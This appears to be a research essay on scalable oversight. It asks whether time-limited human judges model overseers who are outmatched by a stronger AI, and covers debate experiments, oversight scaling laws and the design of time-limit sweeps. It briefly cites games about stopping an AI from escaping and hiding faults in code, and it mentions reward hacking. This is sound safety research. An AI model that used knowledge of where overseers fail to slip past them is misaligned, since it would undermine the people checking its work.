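The stand-in argument's fourth premise is that a method that works across a time gap also works across a capability gap. The two gaps can look identical in a test with a single time limit, so they are easiest to define by how the judge's accuracy changes with more time. With a time gap, accuracy rises until it reaches the reference score, which is that of untimed readers or experts, while with a capability gap it levels off below that score.

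### Two judges with the same score

Imagine questions with four options, and a judge whose accuracy after *t* seconds is given by this formula:

accuracy = 0.25 + (*A* − 0.25)(1 − exp(−*t*/*T*))

With no time, the judge guesses and is right in a quarter of cases. As the time allowed increases, accuracy approaches *A*, the judge's ceiling. After *T* seconds, accuracy has risen 63 per cent of the way from guessing to the ceiling, and after 3*T* seconds, 95 per cent.

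Nora is able but slow, with a ceiling of 93 per cent and a *T* of 150 seconds. Max is quick but lacks some of the knowledge the questions require, with a ceiling of 56 per cent and a *T* of 10 seconds.

| Time allowed | Nora | Max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 29% | 45% |
| 45 seconds | 43% | 56% |
| 90 seconds | 56% | 56% |
| 5 minutes | 84% | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 92% | 56% |

Nora and Max both score 56 per cent at 90 seconds, so an experimenter who tests them only at that limit can't tell them apart. Suppose both get an assistant that makes them ten times faster, perhaps by finding the relevant passage. Nora's score at 90 seconds rises to 93 per cent, but Max's stays at 56 because he had already got as far as he could. The fourth premise is false for this kind of help, though it could still be true of help that raises the highest score the judge can reach.

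Most judges presumably have both gaps. A judge with a ceiling of 75 per cent and a *T* of 60 seconds would score 64 per cent at 90 seconds. If the reference is 93 per cent, the time gap accounts for 11 of the 29 missing points and the capability gap for the other 18. A method that recovered 80 per cent of the time gap and nothing else would bring this judge to 73 per cent, less than a third of the way from 64 to the reference.

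Real curves are less regular. QuALITY's readers scored 48 per cent with 45 seconds and 91 per cent with no limit, and a curve of this shape through those two points predicts about 87 per cent at five minutes. Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged 49 per cent in five minutes, excluding the one fast reader. They were different people answering a different sample of questions, but reading tasks may also have a differently shaped curve. Readers can find some answers within a minute by keyword search, then find few more until they have read much of the story. An experimenter who stopped at five minutes could mistake that flat stretch for the readers' maximum accuracy. Experiments that vary the time limit can reveal a capability gap only if the longest limit gives ample time to someone who can do the task.

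### The case for treating them alike

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes several ways a machine could surpass people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

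A person overseeing a speed superintelligence, a human-like mind that runs faster, would lack only time. A judge with 90 seconds for a half-hour story has a twentieth of the time the story takes, and so does an overseer with one day to check what such a mind produced in twenty days of its own time. The timed experiment is therefore a fair model of overseeing such a system. The same is roughly true of a collective of a thousand ordinary minds, because nobody would have time to read all its output.

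In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo measures AI systems in human time. He defines a one-hour artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that beats most human experts who are given an hour, on most cognitive tasks. He says it would have to handle exam papers and most white-collar tasks, for example, while a one-month AGI would have to write large programs and make new scientific discoveries. This puts the system's ability on the same scale as the judge's time limit, so it becomes natural to say that a judge with five minutes is to a one-hour system as a reviewer with a day is to a one-month system.

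Ngo's definition supports the analogy less than it seems to. It states how much time experts need to compete with the system, but not whether a layperson would ever catch up. Ngo insists on experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. He leaves aside how long the AI itself runs because he expects its usual bottleneck to be whether it can do a task at all. He also thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year, which no time limit on a single judge can represent.

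According to an older argument, patience can replace any amount of ability. In *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that anyone of normal intelligence could carry out any computation, given the right program and enough scrap paper, time and patience. If a superintelligence's thinking is a computation, a patient enough person could do it too. Bostrom then imagined twenty poodles that learn the basic operations of a computer. Copies of their brains run on a vast machine and follow written instructions. At each step the majority's response counts, so a mistake by one bored dog does no harm. With a suitable program, the copies together perform feats of genius.

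A billion steps is a modest computation for a modern machine, but a person who completed one step every ten seconds, day and night, would need over 300 years. A more basic problem for oversight is that no poodle has to understand anything. All the intelligence is in the program, so an overseer who worked this way would need a program they had reason to trust. If they took it from the AI system under review, they would be copying its reasoning without judging it.

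### Buying strength with thinking time

In game-playing programs, researchers can vary ability and thinking time separately. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The network suggests promising moves, and a search then looks ahead from them. More training improves the network's suggestions, and a bigger search gives the program more thinking time.

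On the largest Hex board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search with no loss of strength, so a weaker network could match a stronger one by searching for longer. Jones had expected the exchange to be much less even. He also found that a program with twice its opponent's training won about two thirds of their games. The same would happen if each player drew one random number for every unit of computing and the highest number won. In that game, ability would just be the number of draws, so having less ability would be the same as having less time. Jones says that for now the resemblance to Hex can only count as a coincidence.

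Language models show a similar trade-off between time and ability. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) compared versions of one model saved at different points in its training, on adversarial versions of school maths problems. The researchers added the word "Wait" to make the model keep reasoning. Versions with less training had to write more to get the same number of problems right.

Extra thinking time makes up for less ability only up to a point, however. When Jones gave a fixed network more and more search, its strength rose steeply and then levelled off. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program rated 1,658 without searching and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. (On this scale, called Elo, a player rated 400 points higher can expect to win about 91 per cent of the available game points.) Search therefore added nearly 1,600 rating points,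 but only 137 of them came from the last tenfold increase. A much smaller network, which had learned from the full one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, about 240 points below the full network with 10,000. This comparison slightly favours the full network, since each of the small network's searches presumably takes less computing.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested whether extra thinking time could make up for a language model's smaller size, using maths questions of five levels of difficulty. It compared a model given extra time with one about 14 times larger, holding the total computing for training and answering equal. Since the smaller model takes much less computing to train, it could use more on each question. By the researchers' formula, it could use about 16 times its usual amount per question if it had to answer very many questions, and over 250 times if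 it had to answer few. On easy and medium questions, extra thinking could easily make up for the missing training. On the hardest questions it brought small gains, and the larger model was usually the better use of computing.

Whether extra time helped depended on whether the smaller model could answer the question at all. The same was true of Nora and Max. Extra time helps a model find an answer it sometimes reaches anyway, but does little if the model almost never reaches it.

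More thinking could also make answers worse. When the model revised its answers one after another, it turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers back into wrong ones, until the researchers added a way of choosing the best attempt. A curve that only rises with time therefore overestimates some judges. A related problem appeared in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, where freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they researched them.

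### Where more time stops helping

Long before these experiments, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished between faster minds and better ones. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a "strong" form that would involve more than extra speed. To show the difference, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought many speculations about superintelligence relied on the weak form, and that the strong form was a better guide to the future.

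The comparison with dogs may exaggerate the problem, since people can learn things that dogs can't. But more time doesn't by itself give a reader a concept they lack. Suppose a report of a drug trial says that the researchers checked the results every week and stopped as soon as the difference became statistically significant. This procedure produces many false positives. A reader who has never learned that can reread the sentence ten times and still think the researchers were just being careful. They could find the explanation in any good statistics textbook but would have no reason to look for it.

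GPQA, a test of difficult science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gives an idea of how large such a gap can be. Skilled people from outside the relevant field scored far below the experts, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question. This result can't show whether they would have caught up after a year of study, but an overseer who has to decide within days faces the same gap either way.

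Some problems need no new concept but still take too long to solve in practice. Someone who tests one combination per second will find the right combination of 20 either-or choices in about 12 days at most. With 40 choices, the search could take 35,000 years. A person who sees a pattern that rules out most combinations might finish in an afternoon. By the strict definition, this person has only a time advantage, because the searcher would eventually find the answer too, but for any real overseer the gap is one of capability. A claim that a judge would succeed "given enough time" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies how much time.

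Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied human play in millions of chess positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a win or a draw. In online games where each player had three minutes in total, blunders became much more common as the clock approached zero, but the blunder rate hardly varied with the time remaining when a player had more than about ten seconds left.

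Extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players, so it seems to help most when people know how to use it. If losing time were the same as losing skill, we would expect extra time to help everyone about equally. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a player with a minute left doesn't spend all of it on one move, and we can't tell from three-minute games what an hour of thought would do.

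The difficulty of the position, which Anderson and colleagues measured as the share of legal moves that were blunders, mattered more than either skill or time. Weak players with five to eight seconds left blundered less often in positions where this share was 40 per cent than much stronger players with about fifty seconds left did in positions where it was 80 per cent. An experimenter comparing hurried judges with unskilled ones should therefore give both groups the same questions, since a somewhat harder set could easily hide the difference between the groups.

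Two players can also be equally strong in different ways. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) measured the tension in positions, which is related to how much complexity the players can manage. Tension rose substantially with the players' ratings, but at any given rating it was only slightly higher in games with 10 to 25 minutes per player than in games with three to five. Chess programs also handled tension differently from people of the same strength. Likewise, a judge working under a time limit may match another judge's score but fail on different questions and for different reasons.

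Some people lose very little when their time is cut. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) describes how Magnus Carlsen kept the world chess championship by winning three fast games in a row. He had a quarter of the usual thinking time and plausibly played better than in the twelve slow games before. Three games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a severe-looking time limit need not create much of a gap for an expert.

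### Knowing what one has missed

A judge who has run out of time usually knows it. Someone who has read two pages of a fourteen-page contract can say which twelve are left and ask for another hour. The reader of the drug trial has finished the report and doesn't know there is anything more to ask for.

This matters a great deal if judges can decline to judge cases they are unsure of. Suppose Nora, at 90 seconds, has found the answers to 41 of 100 questions. Guessing at the other 59 would bring her to about 56 right. If she can send questions back, she returns those 59, and all 41 of her verdicts are correct. Max also gets 56 right, but he holds a firm false belief about each of the other 44, so he sends nothing back and 44 wrong verdicts go through. The two score the same when they must answer every question, but an organisation that lets judges send questions back could safely rely only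 on Nora.

The distinction is less clear among real judges. The exam participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment became overconfident only with the assistant's help, so people who lack knowledge often realise that they do. Hurried readers don't know exactly which of their answers are wrong. When judges in the second New York debate study had a stronger incentive to abstain, they gave up more correct answers than wrong ones.

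Hurried judges can probably tell which questions they would get wrong better than unskilled judges can, but an experiment that forces every judge to answer gives them no way to use this advantage. Letting judges send questions back, and recording which ones, would show how large the advantage is. If a hurried group returns mostly the questions it would have got wrong and an unskilled group returns questions almost at random, the two groups present quite different problems for an overseer, even if their average accuracy is the same.

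### Hurry and reliance on advice

An outmatched overseer has to rely on advice they can't check. A time limit may put people in the same position. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. All the symptoms and rules were on the screen, so the puzzles required concentration but no outside knowledge. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 per cent.

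In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without timers or with two on the screen. One timer counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended maximum of one minute per puzzle, which participants could exceed. Participants earned half a point for an inferior medicine.

| Help from the AI | Average score, no timers | Average score, timers | Flawed advice followed, no timers | Flawed advice followed, timers |
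|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after an initial answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

Hurried people depended on the AI more. Advice shown at the start was associated with scores 11 points higher without timers and 23 points higher with them. Hurried people also gave the same answer as the AI more often when its recommendation was inferior or wrong (p = 0.008 for advice shown first). Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since a hurried person could choose the same inferior medicine without the AI. But the pattern supports using time limits as a stand-in, because less time made people behave more like someone who has to trust the system.

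This pattern is not very robust. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes, and agreement with flawed advice rose only from 51 to 56 per cent, which could be chance. People who had worked with timers stayed quick after the timers were removed, so experimenters comparing time limits would do better to assign different people to each.

The effect also depends on which part of the work people rush. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people first formed their own view and then saw the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. Presumably people who are rushed with the advice already on the screen accept it, while people who are rushed after making up their minds keep their own answers. The effect of lower ability wouldn't reverse depending on when the clock started. An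 experimenter can therefore make a hurried judge look dependent or stubborn by changing the order of the steps, even if the total time stays the same.

Some of the reliance on flawed advice has little to do with time. People who often followed it in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, with or without timers. Participants with a spare minute could have checked the advice, because its explanation was an intermediate symptom that they could verify against the rules. An overseer who lacks the necessary knowledge may follow flawed advice just as often, but an extra minute wouldn't help them check it.

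### If the premise holds only in part

Having too little time is like having too little ability when the judge's main difficulty is finding the decisive point, as it seems to have been for some of the model judges in Elasky and colleagues' study. A method that helps hurried readers by pointing them to the right sentence has a reasonable chance of helping an overseer with the same difficulty.

Experimenters could test in advance whether a time limit is a good stand-in for lack of skill by showing unskilled judges the decisive evidence, chosen by an expert, and giving them as long as they like to study it. If the judges now answer correctly, their difficulty was mostly in finding the evidence, and results from hurried judges are likely to carry over. If they still answer incorrectly, a method that only finds evidence faster will not be enough. Kenton and colleagues' objection to hiding the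 text, that it tests only access to information, would also apply to the time limit.

The same approach works for failures. When a false argument has fooled a hurried judge, the experimenter can ask the judge to look again without a time limit. If the judge now notices an invented quotation, the original mistake came from lack of time. Only mistakes that remain after the judge has studied the whole case are good evidence about a capability gap, because an overseer with weeks to spare could make the same kind of mistake.

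Negative results seem at first to be safer to generalize than positive ones. If a method can't help a competent person who is in a hurry, it often seems right to conclude that it won't help someone who also lacks competence. For example, if hurried judges read both sides of a debate properly and still couldn't tell which debater was lying, they would be unlikely to do better if they didn't understand the subject.

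But the inference isn't generally valid. Suppose the method is a one-minute lesson on the concept the questions depend on. Nora already knows the concept, so the lesson just leaves her with 30 of her 90 seconds, and her score falls from 56 to 37 per cent. Max needed the lesson. If it raises his ceiling to 85 per cent, he scores 82 per cent in the same 90 seconds. An experimenter who tried the lesson only on people like Nora would discard a method that works very well for people like Max.

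Something similar may have happened with debate. The debaters' arguments did not help hurried readers in the New York studies, who had the story and the quotations in front of them. Laypeople in Carro and colleagues' study, who had no time limit but knew little about the subjects, improved by 16 points after a debate. Some of that gain may come from facts they learned from the debate, but learning those facts is a large part of the benefit for someone who lacks them.

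A failure with hurried judges is therefore evidence about less able ones only if three conditions hold. The hurried judges must have had time to take in the help. They must not have had an easier way to find the answer, such as a quick search of the text, that made the help unnecessary. And the method must not work mainly by teaching things they already knew. The first New York study fails at least the first two conditions, and the second study probably fails the one about an easier route.

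## Varying the time budget to trace how oversight degrades

Most experimenters have used a single time limit, but they could vary it. They can give the same judge 45 seconds, five minutes or an hour with a story, whereas they can't reduce a judge's knowledge by a chosen amount. They could therefore widen the gap between judge and model in small steps, measure how much an oversight method helps at each step, and find where it stops helping. If the results fell on a smooth curve, experimenters might be tempted to extrapolate to gaps too wide to test.

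### The design of a sweep

A full experiment might use seven time limits, each about twice as long as the one before: 45 seconds, 90 seconds, 3, 6, 12 and 25 minutes, and an hour. It could go like this:

1. Every judge takes a timed reading test. The experimenter uses this test alone to exclude unusually fast readers.
2. Chance decides which time limit a judge gets for the whole experiment, so that habits from one limit don't carry over to another.
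3. Judges answer half of their questions alone and half with help, in random order, with one question per story. The same questions appear at every time limit, and the helper is always the same version of the same model.
4. Readers without a time limit supply the labels. Other untimed readers, whose votes don't affect the labels, supply the reference score.
5. The software records when judges stop. On a random third of the questions, it also locks the answer buttons until the time is up, which shows how much judges lose by stopping early.
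6. Before collecting any data, the experimenter publishes the curve they intend to fit.

The fifth step matters most at the long limits. If judges given an hour usually stop after nine minutes, the last three limits measure much the same thing.

An obvious curve to try is the one from the previous section, in which accuracy climbs from guessing towards a ceiling. Fitting it separately to judges with and without help would show whether the help makes them faster or raises their ceiling. Suppose judges have a ceiling of 91 per cent on four-option questions and a *T* of ten minutes, and the helper makes them three times faster. Their accuracy then rises by about 9 points at 45 seconds, 25 points at five minutes, 5 points at 25 minutes and almost nothing at an hour. If the helper raised their ceiling instead, the gain would last beyond an hour.

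In this example, the gain is largest when the gap is moderate. Someone who tested only limits of five minutes or more would see the gain grow as the limit got shorter, and might wrongly expect it to keep growing. The share of the gap closed is easier to interpret because it falls steadily as the limit gets shorter, from 99 per cent at 25 minutes to 63 per cent at five minutes and 14 per cent at 45 seconds.

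### How many judgments it takes

Differences of a few points are hard to tell from chance. Suppose judges are right 75 per cent of the time under one condition and 80 per cent under another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each condition needs this many independent judgments:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

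Testing seven time limits, each with and without help, would require about 15,300 judgments. If everyone used all their time, these would take about 3,900 hours, more than half of them in the two conditions with a one-hour limit.

Judgments from the same person aren't fully independent, which further raises the number of judgments needed. If each judge answers 20 questions and the correlation between one judge's answers is 0.05, comparing two time limits takes nearly twice as many judgments. Showing that the benefit of help changes with the time limit is also harder than showing that help works. If help raises accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent at one limit and from 60 to 75 at another, detecting the five-point difference between the two gains takes about 2,790 judgments per condition.

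Fitting one curve to all the conditions reduces the number of judgments needed in each, provided the curve has roughly the right shape. Using the same questions throughout also removes some of the noise. But the existing experiments are still far too small to trace how oversight degrades as time gets shorter. Bowman and colleagues had 400 judgments per condition from four people, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than eight to ten points even if every judgment were independent.

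### The points that already exist

Several groups have already measured how well people answer QuALITY questions without help, so researchers have a starting point. The third column again adjusts for random guessing, which makes two-option and four-option questions roughly comparable.

| Time with the text | Right answers | Answers found | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds, four options | 48.2% | 31% | Screened crowdworkers with a bonus for each right answer; much practice |
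| 90 seconds, two options | about 67% | 34% | Different crowdworkers, paid by the question; most stopped early |
| 5 minutes, four options | 48.6% | 31% | Four people from another company, after excluding a fast reader |
| No limit, four options | 91.2% | 88% | Readers answered 20 questions per text, and their votes helped set the labels |

Taken at face value, the table shows that extra time doesn't help for the first five minutes and then helps a great deal. This could be true if, as suggested earlier, keyword searches soon stop finding answers. In that case, cutting the limit from five minutes to 45 seconds wouldn't widen the gap, and a sweep over that range would show nothing about how oversight degrades. The simple curve above would also be the wrong one to fit, because it rises fastest at the start.

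But the confounds are large enough to have produced the flat stretch by themselves. With the fast reader included, the average at five minutes would be about 57 per cent. Accuracy at 45 seconds also rose by 19 points over the six rounds of data collection, so those readers may have been better at searching. A sweep with random assignment would settle this and take little time, since it needs only the short conditions.

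### Limits on model judges

Model judges would make a sweep much cheaper. An experimenter can cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a judge uses to reason. The experimenter can also give the same judge the same question at every limit, because the judge keeps no memory of earlier attempts.

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 13 small models could judge whether another model's answer was correct, with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. On general reasoning, eight of the 13 judged better with the higher limit, and one improved from 71 to 95 per cent on a test of what pronouns refer to. On maths, eight of the 13 did better with ten tokens. The judges could see the correct answer, so in maths they often had only to compare two numbers, and extra reasoning could add little. Seeing the answer also makes the task a poor model of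 oversight. The instructions differed too, since only the ten-token version told judges to look just at the final answer.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tests models that check clinical notes written by AI, using identical instructions with and without room for reasoning. Reasoning raised the judge's score by 0.101 with plain instructions, but by only 0.013 with carefully engineered ones, a difference that could be chance. Good instructions may have partly substituted for thinking time. If the same is true of people, how much a given time limit handicaps them will depend on how well the experimenter has trained them.

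More budget also doesn't always help a judge who has too many things to decide at once. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had a model grade an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. They measured its agreement with experts on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the model judged all the criteria in a single run, it scored 0.604, and with several times the budget it scored 0.598. When the researchers divided that larger budget among separate runs, each covering a few of the criteria, the score rose to 0.789. On an arithmetic task, however, a larger budget for the single run solved the problem completely.

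The effect of the number of decisions also depends on the judge. In clinical trial assessments with 22 questions each, splitting up the questions helped the weakest of three models but not the two stronger ones. An experiment that varies human judges' time limits should therefore keep the number of questions per story constant. In the QuALITY data, hurried readers answered one question per story, while untimed readers answered 20.

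Some limits rarely constrain model judges, as also happened with people. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), model judges on two of the tasks had a soft limit of 40 tool uses, but even a thorough judge typically needed only 10 to 30. A plot of accuracy against the limit would place these judges at 40, although most of them worked as if there were no limit. It is safer to plot the number of tool uses as well as the limit.

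Experimenters can also vary the number of debate rounds, but this has had little effect so far. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between two turns and four. They note that in theory extra turns help only on harder problems, and their experiment used grade-school maths.

### Ability measured in Elo points

Researchers can also vary the gap directly by pairing weaker and stronger models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side oversees the other, with each model playing both roles against the others. The researchers used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. If the opponent's rating in a game is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's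 expected chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), or 9 per cent for a gap of 400.

Engels and colleagues expected ratings in a game to be flat among models too weak to play it, rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once models play as well as the game allows. They found all three parts of this pattern in a simple counting game.

In the debate game, two debaters argued for three rounds before a judge, who was the overseer. Judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat, presumably because two stronger debaters on opposite sides largely cancel each other out. The pattern was similar on three of the four question sets, including QuALITY with the stories hidden from the judge. On the fourth, both ratings were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

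Engels and colleagues also estimated how oversight declines as the gap grows. They assumed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every link has to hold. Even with the best number of links, the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points was:

- 51.7 per cent for debate
- 13.5 per cent for Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor
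- 10.0 per cent for finding deliberately hidden faults in programs
- 9.4 per cent for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario

Debate leads the other games mostly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so all four figures come from extending straight lines beyond the data. The researchers say such lines eventually flatten, but the data don't show where.

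These results suggest that varying only the overseer's time may not be enough. It might be enough in debate, because the judge's ability mattered and the debaters' did not. But in the programming game, the attackers' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' barely rose. Stronger attackers mostly produced more faults that worked, rather than faults that were harder to spot. Varying overseers' time against a single attacker would therefore miss most of the decline in oversight as attackers get stronger. A better experiment would combine several time limits with several models of different strength.

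General ability may also be the wrong measure of the gap. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped a judge that solved 65 per cent of the programming problems supervise a model that solved 74 per cent. It did not measurably help when the judge solved 59 per cent and the model 68 per cent, which is almost the same gap, or when the gap was wider, at 52 and 65 per cent. Across these three pairings, the benefit of debate showed no clear relationship to the gap in solving ability. The critic's advantage over the judge, described earlier, was a better guide to whether debate would help.

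Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different quantity to extrapolate. They measure how much more reward an adviser gets for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, and plot this against how persuasive the adviser is. A judge who believes whatever a mostly honest model says would score well on accuracy but not on this measure. In their experiment, which had one judge and 100 questions, the advantage of arguing for the truth grew as debaters became more persuasive, but there was no such trend in consultancy. They caution that the trend in debate is not guaranteed to hold for superhuman systems.

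### A 27-hour task and a five-minute review

Time could also serve as a common scale for the model's work and the judge's. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon on its reference page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

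If a reviewer has five minutes to review the result of a 27-hour task, the ratio of task length to review time is about 320. For a QuALITY story that takes 25 minutes to read, the ratio is 5 with a five-minute limit, 17 with 90 seconds and 33 with 45 seconds. To reach 320 with the same story, the experimenter would have to give judges less than five seconds, and they could hardly do more than guess. A reviewer with five minutes can at least run a program or read its summary, so the two situations are very different even though the ratio is the same.

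An experimenter can check whether the ratio of time to text length is the right measure by changing both in proportion. Judges could have 45 seconds for 2,000 words, 90 seconds for 4,000 and three minutes for 8,000. If only the ratio matters, they will be equally accurate in all three cases. If accuracy rises with the time limit, part of the difficulty is that some tasks, such as getting one's bearings, take the same time however long the text is, and results from short texts will underestimate accuracy on long ones.

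Doing a task can also take far longer than checking it. If a careful review of the 27-hour task takes three hours, a reviewer with five minutes has 1/36 of the time needed, close to the fraction in the 45-second condition with a QuALITY story. If an automatic test can confirm the result in a minute, five minutes is enough. The more useful ratio is therefore the time a proper review takes divided by the time available, but this is harder to measure, and it may not exist for a system that does what no person can do.

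METR also doesn't count some kinds of long work as long tasks. By its definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Looking for needles in a very large haystack doesn't count either, since many people could share the search. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Many QuALITY questions are closer to the haystack, because the hurried reader's difficulty is mostly the amount of text to search. Someone reviewing a long task may also have too much to understand.

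The 27-hour figure is uncertain. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual differences between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that applies to the newer tasks too, the ratio could be from 140 to 750. Even 140 is four times the largest ratio in the QuALITY experiments.

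### Extending the curve

Suppose assisted judges are right on 80 per cent of two-option questions at a ratio of 5 and on 75 per cent at a ratio of 33. These points fit a curve on which accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points every time the ratio doubles. They also fit a curve on which the judges' lead over guessing shrinks by a fixed proportion with every unit added to the ratio. At a ratio of 320, accuracy would be 69 per cent on the first curve and 54 per cent on the second, which is barely better than guessing. The curves differ by only one percentage point at the ratio for a 90-second limit, which lies between the two measured points. Telling them apart there would take nearly 14,000 judgments, even if the experimenter knew the other two points exactly.

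Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes increased difficulty much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time. A researcher who had only the 2-to-30-minute tasks would have concluded that length scarcely matters. The flat stretch in the QuALITY data may be equally misleading.

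No amount of data at small ratios can rule out that judges will make a different kind of mistake at larger ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The two models had similar designs and training, and the researchers warn that a gap between people and superhuman AI may involve qualitatively different failures. The same caution applies to experiments that use time limits to stand in for that gap.

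Extrapolation is more trustworthy if it has already worked once. An experimenter could fit the curve to ratios up to 20, publish its prediction for a ratio of 100, and then test it with a five-hour text and a three-minute limit. The main obstacle is producing the answer key, since three untimed readers would need a total of 81 hours to read a 27-hour text.

Oversight of software can be measured more directly. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so nobody has to spend 27 hours producing an answer key. Researchers could take a model's attempts at tasks near its time horizon, where about half fail, and ask programmers which ones succeeded without showing them the scores. The programmers would have five minutes, half an hour, three hours or a full day, with or without help from another model. This would measure oversight at a ratio of 320 instead of predicting it. The automatic scores are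 an imperfect key, however. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole, so a programmer who rejects a solution that passed the automatic scoring may sometimes be right.
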